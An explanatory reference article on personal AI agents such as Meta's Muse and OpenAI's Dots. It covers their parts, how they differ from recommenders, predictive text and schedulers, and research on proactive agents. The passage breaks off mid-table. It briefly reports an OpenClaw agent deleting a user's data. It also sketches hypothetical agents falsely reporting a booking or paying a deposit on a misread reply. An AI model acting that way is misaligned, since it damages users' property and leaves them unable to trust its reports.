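# Personal AI agents that act for their users across services

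## What a personal AI agent is and what it is made of

A personal AI agent is software that keeps running between conversations, records what one user wants, and acts for that user in outside services such as email, calendars, airlines and shops. Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots, both released in September 2026, are examples. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, a personal agent may change a booking while its user is asleep, so whoever sets it up has to decide beforehand which services it can access and what it may do in them.

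### One errand, from the email to the calendar

Suppose Ana is booked on a flight from Lisbon to Vienna on Thursday afternoon and has a meeting in Vienna at ten on Friday morning. On Wednesday evening the airline emails her that it has cancelled the flight and that she can pick another at no charge. Ana is at dinner and does not see the email.

Her agent is always connected to her mailbox and starts when the new email arrives. It reads the message, checks Thursday and Friday in her calendar and finds the meeting. It has noted from earlier trips that Ana takes aisle seats and would rather land late at night than leave before 7 a.m. The agent then logs in to the airline's website and finds two replacement flights. One leaves on Thursday at 9:10 p.m., and the other leaves on Friday at 6:30 a.m. and lands after the meeting has begun. The agent sends Ana the details of the Thursday flight, including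 the 1:40 a.m. arrival, and waits for her reply.

She replies yes. The agent selects the flight and an aisle seat, waits for the airline's confirmation, moves the calendar entry, records what it did, and schedules a flight status check for noon on Thursday.

### The parts

A language model does the reading and choosing in this errand. It is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a mailbox or press a button by itself. In Ana's case, its input includes the airline's email, the notes about seats and early mornings, some general instructions, and a list of tools with descriptions. Its output is either a message for Ana or a request, in a fixed format, to use a tool, such as one to search the calendar for Friday.

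The harness is the ordinary program around the model. It assembles the model's input, reads the output, carries out any tool request the permissions allow, and adds the result to the next input. Because every action passes through the harness, it can enforce limits even when the model doesn't follow its instructions. For example, the model will probably comply if Ana's instructions say never to send mail, but it cannot send mail through the harness if the harness has no permission to do so.

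An agent's harness and model are separate enough that a company can reuse one and swap the other. According to Latent Space's *Unpacking ChatGPT Work*, OpenAI's agent for office tasks runs on the harness of Codex, the company's coding tool, with the programmers' controls hidden. The agent works inside an isolated cloud machine, which has 8 processors, 20 GB of memory and a 64 GB disk for Pro subscribers. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that in November 2026 OpenAI began routing tasks from Dots to several models, some of which need less computing power than its top model at the time. An agent can therefore get better or worse at a task even if its user changes no settings, and a test of one model gives only partial evidence about the agent.

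A connector is a link through which the agent reads from or writes to a particular service. The service provides a channel for programs, the user grants access to it, and the data come back in separate fields such as sender, date and text. Ana's mail and calendar have connectors, but her airline doesn't, so the agent uses a browser there. It reads the page, clicks and types much as she would, using a password that the harness stores apart from the model. A browser reaches far more services than connectors do, but a redesigned page or an unexpected pop-up can disrupt the work. The site's owner may also object. Resy, a restaurant booking service, has made clear that it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*.

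A connected agent cannot always do everything in a service that its user can, and in 2025 this limit applied even to a leading product. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) explains that its connectors let the agent see information, so that it could summarise an inbox or find a free hour for a meeting. To take an action on the same site, the agent still needed the user to take over the browser and log in. Muse is more flexible. Meta's *Introducing Muse* explains that the user chooses whether it may only read mail or may also send it. A buyer therefore can't tell from the word "connected" on a settings page whether the agent can write as well as read in a given service.

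Memory is a separate part because the model retains nothing from one run to the next. Information carries over only if the harness stores it and puts it back into the input. Ana's agent stores her preferences and the state of unfinished work, such as the flight check due on Thursday. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the harness has to select from the store, and a preference that it fails to retrieve has no effect on the agent's choice. A new agent can start with existing memories. Each agent in OpenAI's Dots product, called a dot, begins with what ChatGPT already remembers about the user, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*.

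Finally, the agent needs a trigger to start working when Ana is not talking to it. The trigger can be an event, such as the arrival of the airline's email, or a scheduled time, such as noon on Thursday. In products that companies call "always on", the harness has to keep running to wait for triggers, but the model doesn't have to run until one arrives.

### The loop

Once active, the agent repeats four steps: it observes, decides, acts and records. To observe, the harness collects new information and gives it to the model. The model decides by producing a message or a tool request. The harness acts by carrying out that request, and the agent records the request and the result. The result becomes part of the next observation.

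Ana's errand might take a dozen or more rounds, with one to read the email, one or two for the calendar, several to work through the airline's pages, and one to write to her. The loop pauses when the agent needs an answer from her and ends when the model's output marks the job as finished or the harness reaches a limit on time or cost.

Feeding each result back into the loop lets the agent recover from problems. Suppose the airline's site shows an error after the agent clicks "confirm". If the next observation includes the error page, the model can try again or tell Ana. If the agent treats the click as success, it will move the calendar entry and report a booking that does not exist, and Ana may not find out until she gets to the airport. The agent also needs the record to resume after a pause without booking twice, and Ana needs it to see what happened.

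One of OpenAI's launch demonstrations followed the same pattern, but with a much less obvious trigger. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a dot that detects that its user is working through dinner, checks the calendar and suggests two food deliveries with prices. After the user picks one, the dot pulls up the order and waits for approval before placing it. Because this was the company's own demonstration, it is good evidence of how the dot is meant to work, but not of how often it succeeds.

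### Three defining properties

Persistence means that the agent keeps its memory and unfinished work after the conversation ends and can start again without the user opening it. A saved chat transcript alone does not make an agent persistent. A user can test this by closing the app and checking whether the agent still makes progress on the task.

Personalisation means that the agent keeps a model of a particular user and uses it to make choices. If another passenger on Ana's cancelled flight has no meeting on Friday and dislikes arriving at night, the same software should propose something different.

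In this reference, an agent acts in an outside service when it changes something in a system that somebody else runs, such as by booking a seat, sending a message or making a payment. These changes affect people who never chose to deal with an agent, and the user often cannot reverse them alone. An email drafted in the agent's own workspace counts only once the agent sends it.

These properties cause trouble mainly when one program has all of them. A wrong note about Ana's preferences would do little harm in software that only answered questions, because she would see the strange answer and ignore it. In an agent that persists and acts, the same note can keep causing wrong bookings until somebody finds and corrects it.

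### From software agents to Muse and Dots

The idea of a personal agent is decades older than the language models that now drive such agents. In 1987 John Sculley, then head of Apple, presented a video called "Knowledge Navigator", which showed people working with a fictional software agent. Researchers in the 1990s built real ones, among them Pattie Maes at MIT, whose agents learned to handle mail and meetings by watching their users. In 1997 Stan Franklin and Art Graesser tried to define what separated an agent from any other program. Their criteria, which still fit, were reaction to the environment, autonomy, goals and persistence. The early agents could do only a narrow range of tasks because programmers had to build in each kind, and they could fail on a cancellation email with unfamiliar wording.

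Voice assistants such as Apple's Siri, which came to the iPhone in 2011, brought a more limited version of the idea to a mass audience. They could set a timer or send a text, usually one spoken command at a time, using functions that developers had built in advance.

ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released on 17 July 2025, could do a far wider range of tasks. It worked on its own virtual computer, which had a browser for reading text, another for clicking through pages as a person would, a command line and connectors. OpenAI's examples included planning a Japanese breakfast for four and buying the ingredients. Pro subscribers had 400 messages a month and most other paying users had 40. The agent could repeat a finished task on a schedule, such as a report every Monday morning, but it did not find new tasks for itself. Isa Fulford, one of its developers, said on the investment firm Sequoia Capital's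 podcast that "right now every agent task is initiated by the user", and that memory and personalisation would matter for agents. ChatGPT agent could therefore act in outside services but had only the beginnings of the other two properties.

OpenClaw, which came from outside the large companies, supplied more of them. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published it in late 2025 under a different name, and it spread quickly in early 2026. It is a free, open-source harness. Users install it on their own computers, connect it to a language model of their choice, and write to it through messaging apps such as WhatsApp or Telegram. Anybody can copy and run the code, so there is no reliable count of users. Users also bear the risk of a bad set-up themselves. Summer Yue, who works at Meta, drew wide attention with her account of an OpenClaw agent deleting her data after she gave it access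 to her email. Axios recalled the episode when Meta launched its own agent.

Meta released that agent, Muse, in the United States on 8 September 2026. Each Muse runs on its own virtual machine in Meta's cloud, with a built-in browser that the user can watch. A separate program called Sentinel controls what leaves the machine. People can use Muse through its own app, on the web or in WhatsApp. It connects to email, calendars and other apps that the user selects, and it can pay through Link, Stripe's checkout service. Muse has a free tier, which Meta expects to be enough for most people, and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month.

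OpenAI followed with Dots on 29 September. A dot also has its own cloud computer, which its user can open at any time. With permission, the dot can work directly on the user's laptop too. It connects to more than 4,000 apps through OpenAI's plugins, as Riley (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*. Users talk to it in ChatGPT, Slack or Microsoft Teams. Since 28 October, some American subscribers have also been able to text their dot, and the dot can text them first, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*.

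Meta offered Muse to everyone, while OpenAI began with high-end subscribers, mostly developers, and allowed each of them one dot, as Fried (2026) noted in *OpenAI debuts dots, its assistant to take on Muse*. Individuals needed a Pro plan at $100 a month. OpenAI limited access largely because of cost, since an agent that works in the background uses a great deal of computing power. Forlini reported that, according to OpenAI, more efficient models had since made wider access possible. On 2 December, OpenAI opened Dots to the $20 Plus plan and extended them to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. The examples in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* are now mostly domestic. In one, a dot finds that the price of a television bought a few weeks earlier has dropped by $300, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

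User counts exist mainly for Muse, and they measure different things. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on 21 October that more than 10 million people had used it, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026). That total includes people who tried it only once. Zuckerberg also said that about 25% of those who had created a Muse were using it daily, according to *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (Сизов, 2026). If that percentage applies to the same 10 million, roughly 2.5 million people were using it daily.

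The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reports internal data from a few weeks after the launch. Each week, more than 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt, and more than 4 million used it in any way. Some of the additional users may only have opened the app, but an agent that works without being asked will also have users who benefit from it in a week when they type nothing. Counting prompts, the usual way to measure chatbot use, will tend to undercount an agent's users.

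Forlini's report on the December expansion of Dots doesn't say how many people use it. OpenAI announced that ChatGPT as a whole had reached 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers, according to Sina's *ChatGPT付费用户突破1亿！OpenAI扩大Dots开放范围* (2026). The subscriber count roughly indicates how many people could now switch a dot on, but probably far fewer have done so.

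## How to tell a personal agent from a recommender, predictive text or an automatic scheduler

Many features of Muse and Dots have older counterparts. Shops suggest products, phones complete sentences, and calendar programs find free hours. Each does one part of what Ana's agent did after the airline cancelled her flight, and some of their makers advertise AI too. They differ from a personal agent in what they take in, what they produce, and who finishes the job.

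### Recommenders

A recommender ranks items, such as films, posts or restaurants, by how likely a person is to respond to them, for example by clicking, buying or watching for a minute. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, describe the core of a recommender as a scoring function that takes a user, an item and a context, such as the time of day, and returns the expected value of showing that item. The program scores a large set of candidates and shows the highest first.

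One well-known way to compute the score is matrix factorisation, which became dominant during the Netflix Prize, a prediction contest that ran from 2006 to 2009. It represents every user and every item by a list of numbers, typically 20 to 100 of them. The program multiplies the user's list by the item's list, position by position, and adds up the results to get a score. If each list had only two numbers, Ana's might be 0.9 and 0.2, a fish restaurant's 0.8 and 0.1, and a steakhouse's 0.1 and 0.9. The fish restaurant would score 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 and the steakhouse 0.27, so Ana would see the fish restaurant first. Training adjusts the numbers in the lists until the scores fit what users clicked, watched or bought in the past. Most large systems now use neural networks to produce the lists, but compare the lists in much the same way.

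Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system* describes a working recommender. The system gathers public posts, collects signals about them and the viewer, and ranks the posts. It predicts responses such as whether the viewer will open the author's profile, skip the first post or turn on the sound. Its signals include the time the viewer has spent on an author over the past 84 days. The system draws on a detailed record of each person, but uses it only to choose and order posts in Meta's own app.

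Users can respond only to what they see, so the record of their responses is hard to interpret. De Pasquale and colleagues point out that a missing click may mean the program never showed the item, rather than that the user disliked it. The ranking also shapes the data for the next round of training, so small distortions can grow.

### Predictive text

Predictive text estimates which words a writer is likely to want and offers them. The simplest version is a dictionary with a weight on each word. Hämäläinen, Rueter and Alnajjar (2026) built such dictionaries for five languages, including Livonian and Skolt Sami, in *Open-Source FUTO Keyboard Layouts and Predictive Text for a Few Endangered Languages*. They estimated the probability of each word form by multiplying three figures: how common its part of speech is, how common the word is within that part of speech, and how often the word takes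 that form. The keyboard lists more probable words first. The dictionaries don't record which words tend to follow which.

Gmail's Smart Compose suggests ways to complete phrases in an email. According to *Gmail Smart Compose* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2019), its language model used the text typed so far, the subject line, the message the user was answering, the date and time, and the user's locale. At almost every keystroke, the system extended several candidate phrases word by word, kept the most probable ones, and scored each by its probability, adjusted for length. Gmail displayed only the best candidate, and only if its score passed a threshold.

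The threshold matters because accuracy falls quickly as suggestions get longer. When Chen and colleagues compared suggestions with what people had written, the largest of four models matched the text 85% of the time for one-word suggestions and 44% for five-word ones. A wrong phrase did little damage, since it entered the email only if the writer accepted it.

Even an ignored suggestion takes some attention, though. Li and Feit (2026), in *Simulating Word Suggestion Usage in Mobile Typing*, cite evidence that people check the suggestion list much more often than they pick from it, and that picking a word can be up to three times more demanding than an ordinary keystroke. They also built a model of a typist and varied the accuracy of the suggestions. With higher accuracy, the simulated typist used suggestions more, but also relied on them too much and failed more often. The best trade-off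 came at an accuracy of around 60–70%. Simulated typists are weaker evidence than real ones, but the result is a reason to doubt that better software always needs less checking.

### Automatic schedulers

An automatic scheduler places events in a calendar under constraints. In version 1.0 of Reclaim, a commercial scheduling program, users enter what they want to make time for, how long it takes, the acceptable hours and any due date. They also give each item one of four priorities, from critical to low. The program then fills the free time. A higher-priority item can displace a lower one, but due dates also count, so a high-priority task due next month may be scheduled after a medium-priority task due tomorrow.

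Reclaim keeps adjusting the calendar afterwards. If a user books a meeting over a 3 p.m. dog walk, Reclaim moves the walk to the next suitable time, usually within about 15 seconds. If the meeting is an invitation from somebody else, Reclaim moves the walk only after the user answers "yes" or "maybe". By default, Reclaim treats events it did not create as critical and schedules its own around them.

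A scheduler can work only with what people have put into it. Google Calendar, Outlook and Microsoft Teams can all compare several people's calendars and list the times when everybody is free. According to *Togedule* (2025), people still have to confirm a time because some appointments and preferences aren't in the calendars. Scheduling mistakes also do more harm than a bad word suggestion. *PEARL* (2026), which deals with overlapping invitations, notes that small errors compound and that a wrong picture of somebody's preferences leads directly to badly spent time.

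### Six questions

Six questions separate these programs from a personal agent. They work better when asked about a single feature than about a whole product, because one app often contains several kinds of software.

| Question | Recommender | Predictive text | Automatic scheduler | Personal agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does it observe? | Views, clicks and purchases, mostly on one platform | The text so far, and sometimes the writer's earlier text | Calendars, priorities, acceptable hours, due dates | Mail, calendars, web pages and whatever else the user connects |
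| How long does it remember? | Hours to months of behaviour, or longer | From one message to a lasting record of the user's style | Until the user changes the rules | From task to task, for as long as the harness stores the information |
| What does it output? | A ranked list | A word or phrase | An event or a new time for one | Messages, bookings, payments and other actions |
| Who takes the last step? | The user, by clicking or buying | The user, by accepting the words and sending them | Often the program, within the user's rules | The agent, sometimes after the user approves |
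| How many services can it change? | Only its own display | One text field | Usually one calendar system | Several, including some that have no connector |
| What does a wrong output cost the user? | Attention, or a poor choice | A glance or a correction | A missed or badly timed meeting | Money, a broken promise, or linked errors in several places |

The last step is the one that changes something outside the program. Ana approved her new flight, but the agent took the last step because it selected the flight on the airline's site and waited for the confirmation. If it had only sent her a link to book the flight herself, it would have acted as a recommender.

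Software counts as a personal agent when it remembers one user across tasks, takes the last step itself, and can do so in services other than its maker's. The user can judge from the remaining answers how closely to watch it. An agent can still wait for a request, and starting work unasked doesn't make software an agent, since a scheduler can do that too.

### One dinner, four programs

Suppose Ana wants to have dinner with her friend Joana next week. Joana mentioned in an email last spring that she had stopped eating meat. Ana has promised to look after her sister's children on Tuesday evening, but she has not put this in her calendar.

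A restaurant app with a recommender can show Ana places she is likely to book, with the fish restaurant at the top. It can use the date and the number of guests if she enters them. It has no information about Joana's diet or which evening suits both of them, and Ana has to choose a restaurant and make the booking herself.

Predictive text helps Ana write the invitation. After "Are you free for dinner next", it will probably offer "week". It might also offer "Tuesday", but only because people often write that, not because anybody is free then. Ana accepts or ignores the word and sends the message herself.

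If both women share their calendars, a scheduler can find that Tuesday and Thursday are open and put the dinner on Tuesday. Joana's promise is not in her calendar, so she has to decline. The scheduler can then look for another evening, but it can't find a restaurant unless its developers built that in.

Ana can give her agent the errand in one sentence. It searches her mail, finds the remark about meat, and writes to Joana offering Tuesday and Thursday. Joana picks Thursday. The agent opens a booking site, skips the steakhouse, reserves a table and adds the dinner to Ana's calendar. If Joana writes on Wednesday that she is ill, it can cancel the table and suggest another week, even though nobody wrote a rule for that case. It cannot book everywhere because some services, like Resy, object to automated agents.

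The agent still uses a recommender, because the booking site ranks the restaurants it lists. Sun (2026), in *A Position Paper on Recommender Systems in the Era of Autonomous Agents*, expects this to become common, with agents sending precise requirements to several platforms and combining the answers. Sun thinks people can delegate transactions, which they value for the result, but not entertainment, which they value for the experience.

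A mistake by the agent can also do the most harm. Suppose Joana replies, "Thursday could work, I'll let you know." If the model treats this as a yes, the agent may pay a deposit for the table, block out Thursday evening in Ana's calendar and send Joana a confirmation that puzzles her. Ana then has to find errors in three places, all caused by one misreading.

### Hard cases

Some schedulers move other people's meetings without asking. Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, can do this in Outlook and Teams. The user turns this on for a particular event and may choose acceptable days and times. If the user later accepts or creates a conflicting event, Copilot moves the original one to the nearest free time within those limits. It handles only personal appointments and meetings with one other person, and it stops after moving an event five times. The other person gets an ordinary update, as if the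 user had made the change.

This Copilot feature keeps running, completes the action itself and affects somebody else. It is still a scheduler, because it can only move one event to a time the user has accepted in advance, and its only information about the user comes from a short form. It can't handle cases that need interpretation. If the other person declines, Copilot stops managing the meeting because it can't tell whether that person wants a new time or no meeting at all. A personal agent could read the person's message or write to ask.

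PTIME, an older research system, is harder to classify. It was a calendar assistant that learned its user's preferences over time and helped with meeting requests in email and with reserving venues (Berry, Gervasio and colleagues, 2011). If it completed reservations itself, it was a personal agent for a narrow kind of task, but if the user had to confirm each reservation with the venue, it was a scheduler that learned preferences.

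A standing bank payment sends money every month without a new request, using the recipient, amount and date the customer has set. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, discuss a similar case, a payroll program, and ask whether it would count as an agent if it started itself on a certain day of the month. They exclude ordinary payroll programs because the output does not normally affect what the program later takes in, and because the program runs once and then stops until something calls it again. The standing payment is less clear, because if the bank's program checks the balance before paying, last month's payment has changed what it reads this month.

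The standing payment is easier to classify using the six questions. It is not an agent, because it keeps no model of the customer and makes no choices. Its mistakes can still be expensive, for example if rent keeps going to a former landlord, so a high cost of error does not by itself make software an agent.

An if-this-then-that rule connects services so that, for example, any email containing "flight cancelled" triggers a text message and a calendar reminder. Such a rule can change as many services as an agent can, but the user chose both the condition and the response. It does nothing if the airline writes "your flight will not operate", and it texts the user about a newsletter on how to cope with a flight cancelled at short notice. Using a language model to check the condition would fix some of these errors. Letting the model choose the response as well would make the rule close to an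 agent, especially if the model also kept notes on the user.

A shopping subscription that sends coffee every six weeks is a standing order. Some sites instead estimate when a customer will run out and ship more without asking. Such a site keeps a record of the customer's purchases, predicts a need and acts on it, but only in the seller's own shop, and the seller earns more if the estimate runs early. It is best understood as a recommender that also places the order. An agent acting for the customer could compare other shops or check the calendar to see whether the customer will be away.

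Several of these programs act on their own without being agents. An everyday example is the iPhone's Auto-Correction, which is on by default and replaces misspelled words as the user types. According to Apple's *How to use Auto-Correction and predictive text*, recent versions briefly underline a changed word so that the user can tap it and choose another. The feature acts many times a day without approval, but each action affects one word that the user has just typed and can see.

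Personalisation does not make a system an agent either. The same iPhone keyboard bases its suggestions on past conversations, writing style and websites visited in Safari, and Instagram's recommender can draw on weeks of viewing behaviour. Either may have more data about Ana than an agent she set up yesterday, but neither can rebook her flight.

### Is "agent" only a marketing label?

A sceptic could accept the whole table but object that it shows only differences of degree. A personal agent observes and remembers more and reaches more services, but recommenders and schedulers also do these things to some extent. On this view, companies use the word "agent" to sell the latest version of an existing technology.

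Franklin and Graesser's paper gives this objection considerable support. They compared ten definitions of an agent and found no general agreement. One, from a leading AI textbook, covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. Every program fits that definition if input counts as sensing and output as acting. They therefore proposed a stricter one, in which an autonomous agent is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, pursues its own agenda, and acts in ways that affect what it senses later.

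They acknowledge that a thermostat meets this definition. They add that a spell checker that corrected text during typing "might well be an agent", which suggests that Auto-Correction could be one too. They accept this because they expect any definition of a real-world concept to have fuzzy edges. *Who Are We Recommending To?* (2026) likewise places delegation on a spectrum that depends on context, from agents that act alone in transactions to people who stay closely involved in experiences.

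There is no sharp boundary, as the sceptic says. But Franklin and Graesser distinguish two meanings of "agent": one who acts, and one who acts in place of another with permission. Their definition covers only the first, broader meaning, so it includes thermostats. A personal agent also fits the second. When it books a table for Ana, the restaurant's agreement is with her, and she pays if she does not turn up.

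They also list properties that only some agents have, such as learning, communication and flexibility. They call an agent flexible if its actions are not scripted. Of these properties, flexibility changes what a user has to supervise the most.

A customer supervises a standing payment by checking the recipient, amount and date once, and a user supervises Copilot's rescheduling by looking over the acceptable times. If there are ten times, there are ten possible outcomes, and the user can accept them all in advance. An agent that chooses among ten times and thirty restaurants has 300 combinations, and the wording of its message to Joana adds more. Nobody can approve all of these beforehand, so Ana has to judge instead whether the agent has understood what she wants and read its sources correctly, and whether its actions in different services fit together.

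Sun describes how the first of these can go wrong. A user asks for "a reliable laptop for work", and the agent buys the cheapest machine with decent reviews, although the user also cared about weight, looks and brand. A recommender could misjudge the user just as badly, but it would only produce a poor list, which the user could ignore. This is a thought experiment, so we can't infer from it how often agents make the mistake. Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaMem-v3*, provide some evidence that understanding a user remains difficult. They tested agents on simulated digital lives built from social media activity. The agents completed only a limited portion of the tasks, and had particular trouble with reordering recommendations and acting unprompted.

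The user can reduce the difference by granting fewer permissions. If an agent is only allowed to draft replies, the user's job is to read the text before sending it, as it is with Smart Compose.

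## Software that anticipates and software that waits for a request

An agent that is only allowed to draft replies can do so on request or on its own initiative. Ana can ask it to answer Joana's email, or it can find the unanswered email and write a draft before she has thought about it. The agent needs the same permissions either way and might write the same words, but it has to guess more about what Ana wants if she hasn't asked for a draft.

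Responsive software starts work only when the user asks. Anticipatory software, which research papers usually call proactive, infers a need and starts work without a request. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) defines proactivity as anticipatory behaviour meant to address a user's needs, opportunities or problems without an explicit request.

If Ana types "find me another flight to Vienna tonight", she gives the agent its goal and shows that she wants help and has time to look at an answer. Without that message, the software has to infer the goal, judge whether she wants help with it, and choose when to offer it. It can get one of these wrong and the rest right. If a colleague has already agreed to take Friday's meeting in Vienna, Ana no longer needs a flight, so the goal is wrong. If she enjoys picking her own flights, the goal is right but the help is unwelcome.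 If her phone buzzes while she is giving a toast, only the timing is wrong.

Agents that wait for a request also have to infer what the user wants, since "sort out my trip" leaves most of the goal unstated. But the user has just written and is probably still there, so the agent can ask what she means without interrupting her.

Software can send an unprompted message without anticipating anything, because the user may have asked for it in advance. Ana might have told her agent months ago to send a report every Monday, or to look for another flight whenever an airline cancels one. Hu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Anticipate and Learn* that always-on assistants such as OpenClaw still start most of their unprompted work from schedules and instructions that users have written. Someone judging a product should therefore check whether the user had already stated the goal.

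### Starting alone and working alone

Autonomy is how much the software does without help once it has started. A programmer can tell a coding agent to fix a bug and come back three hours later to find it fixed. That agent is highly autonomous, but it is responsive because it started only when asked. A phone that suggests leaving early because of traffic is anticipatory, but it has little autonomy because it leaves the user to act on the suggestion.

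Oh and colleagues treat what triggers an agent's work and how deeply it intervenes as separate design choices. At the shallowest depth, the agent prepares material without showing it. Next, it suggests an action, and then it executes the action without further confirmation. A user can set different limits for requested and unrequested work. Ana might let her agent book any train she asks for, but only suggest trains she hasn't asked for. With a single "autonomy" switch, she would have to either let the agent book trains she hasn't asked for or stop it from booking the ones she has.

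### From a trigger to a delivery

Anticipation begins when something triggers the software to look for a need. The trigger can be the user's activity, as when Ana adds a meeting in Porto to her calendar and the agent checks the trains. It can also be an outside event, such as the airline's email. Or the harness can start the model at a set hour to review mail, calendar and unfinished tasks. A scheduled review can find problems that no one has sent a message about, such as a passport that expires before a trip, but it uses computing power even on days when it finds nothing.

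Next, the agent has to work out what the user needs. In *HALO*, Pei, Wang and colleagues (2026) sort needs into four types. A dependency is a missing prerequisite for a later activity, such as a passport. A blockage stops something already under way. A risk is harm that has not happened yet, and an opportunity is a benefit the user can miss without loss, such as a refund on a television whose price has dropped. They tested ten models on 400 invented everyday scenarios and had 20 trained annotators judge 8,000 responses. The annotators accepted only 54% to 56% of the responses for each type of need.

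What the agent reads before it alerts the user seems to matter more. For example, Ana's calendar might still show a trip when only her mail shows that she has cancelled it. Among responses that only alerted the user, annotators accepted 59.0% when the model had opened relevant records or files and 40.8% when it had not. Better models also read more, which explains part of this gap. When Pei and colleagues compared responses to the same situation and adjusted for the model, a difference of about nine percentage points remained.

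Once the agent has identified a likely need, it can prepare during idle time, when the user is not working with it. Oh and colleagues give the example of a researcher who is running experiments at nine in the evening. Her agent finds that her paper still lacks a summary and some comparison runs. Starting at once would interrupt her and slow down her experiments, so the agent waits until her processors are free, does the work overnight and shows her the summary the next morning. Waiting suits tasks that can be delayed, like this one, but a fare that the agent finds overnight may be gone by morning.

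Finally, the agent has to decide whether to deliver the result now, later or never. Separating preparation from delivery reduces the harm from a wrong guess. If Ana's agent prepares notes for a meeting that she then cancels, it wastes some computing power, but she doesn't have to find out.

### ProAct, a system that prepares between messages

Hu and colleagues built ProAct, a system that goes through all these steps within a conversation. It prepares information but does not book, buy or send anything, so it lacks one of the defining properties of a personal agent. It is still a useful example because its makers published the thresholds and arithmetic.

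In ProAct's running example, a user asks for a project review meeting at ten the next morning. The system adds it to the calendar, and the user goes quiet. ProAct then uses the conversation and its stored memory to predict what the user will want next. It gives each prediction a reason, a plan for finding the material and a confidence between 0 and 1, and drops any below 0.6. Four remain: slides for the review (0.90), a summary of the project's risks (0.82), an agenda (0.72) and current definitions of some status figures that are outdated in its memory (0.70).

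ProAct then rates each one from 0 to 100 on relevance to the user, the size of the gap in what it has stored, the value that new material would add, and timeliness. The overall score is the average of the four:

score = 0.25 × (relevance + gap + added value + timeliness)

The slides score 0.25 × (95 + 80 + 90 + 95) = 90, and the risk summary scores 82.5. Both pass the threshold of 60, so ProAct searches for material and writes both. The agenda scores about 54, mainly because old templates already cover most of it, and the definitions score 55 because they have little to do with the meeting. ProAct does not search for material for either of these for now.

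A separate calculation decides what happens to finished material:

push score = value to the user − cost of the interruption + 50

The system limits results to between 0 and 100. The slides get 88 − 22 + 50 = 116, which becomes 100, and the risk summary gets 76 − 50 + 50 = 76. Anything above 40 qualifies for a notification, but ProAct immediately sends only the highest-scoring item, so it notifies the user about the slides and holds the risk summary for a suitable later reply. A checklist made from the old agendas gets 45 − 60 + 50 = 35, so ProAct saves it to memory without notifying the user.

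These defaults favor interrupting the user. Because of the added 50, a threshold of 40 lets through material whose estimated cost exceeds its estimated value by almost ten points. To send notifications only when the benefit outweighs the disturbance, a designer would have to set the threshold at 50 or higher.

To test ProAct, Hu and colleagues wrote 200 scenarios in 40 fields, from tax filing to running a farm. Each has a sheet of invented facts and a list of questions, many of which follow naturally from earlier ones. For example, someone who has just learned a savings account's interest rate will probably ask about its fees. A language model played the user and skipped any question that the assistant had already answered. The researchers compared ProAct with other assistants, including one that did nothing between messages and one that searched between messages without predicting the user's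 needs.

| Average per scenario | No idle work | Idle work without prediction | ProAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns to cover every essential need | 8.11 | 8.04 | 6.91 |
| Turns in which the user had to ask | 9.14 | 9.04 | 8.08 |
| Share of claims without support in the facts | 13.2% | 12.4% | 9.5% |
| Extra tokens | 0 | 69,800 | 111,800 |

Background work alone (middle column) saved less than a tenth of a turn and used 69,800 tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. Most of the reduction in turns came from prediction, and ProAct used about 93,000 extra tokens for each turn it saved. Larger search budgets let it anticipate more questions, but the number of turns soon stopped falling.

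A system can make many suggestions and still rarely anticipate what the user will ask. Hu and colleagues adapted an earlier system, ProactiveAgent, which made suggestions on 70% of turns. It answered only 32 of the 1,572 predictable questions before the user asked them, while ProAct answered 703.

ProAct sometimes made a conversation worse. In a scenario about which museum objects to conserve first, the assistant that did no work while idle covered all 14 of the user's needs, while ProAct covered seven because its unrequested material displaced answers the user needed. In three of the 40 fields, ProAct took longer on average than the assistant that only responded.

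The test also favoured ProAct, because its makers built predictable chains of questions into it, and a real user may change the subject. In their detailed example, a conversation about savings and pensions, ProAct needed six turns instead of nine, but two of the three saved turns came from an ordinary first reply that happened to include extra facts, before the predictor had run. The averages over 200 scenarios are more convincing. They support preparing during idle time in conversations with a foreseeable next step, but are little evidence about an agent that works overnight in somebody's mailbox.

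### Proposing first and acting after a yes

*Proactive Agent Research Environment*, or PARE (Nathani, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026), tests whether an assistant can anticipate what a user needs and act on it. It simulates a phone with nine everyday apps, including mail, calendar, shopping and taxis. A language model plays the user and has to move from screen to screen as a person would, while the assistant can call any function directly. In one example, the user has a half-finished shopping list and receives a text from a roommate who has run out of soap. A good assistant offers to add soap to the list.

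The assistant has an observing stage and an executing stage. While observing, it receives the user's actions and the full text of notifications, and it can look things up in any app. Its tools in this stage are read-only, so it cannot change anything even if the model misreads the situation. It ends each turn by waiting or by sending the user a proposal.

If the user rejects the proposal, the assistant goes back to observing. If the user accepts, the harness starts the executing stage with the proposal as the task and gives the assistant access to every function in the apps. The assistant then works alone and messages the user again only when it has finished the task or found it impossible. By accepting, the user therefore approves the goal and all the steps towards it, including steps the proposal did not mention.

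The benchmark has 143 tasks. A coding agent wrote them, and the researchers checked each one. Seven models attempted every task four times, with at most ten turns per attempt.

| Model | Turns with a proposal | Proposals accepted | Runs that succeeded | Tasks solved at least once in four runs | Tasks solved in all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.1% | 67.1% | 42.1% | 64.3% | 16.1% |
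| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 12.8% | 78.2% | 42.0% | 60.8% | 18.2% |
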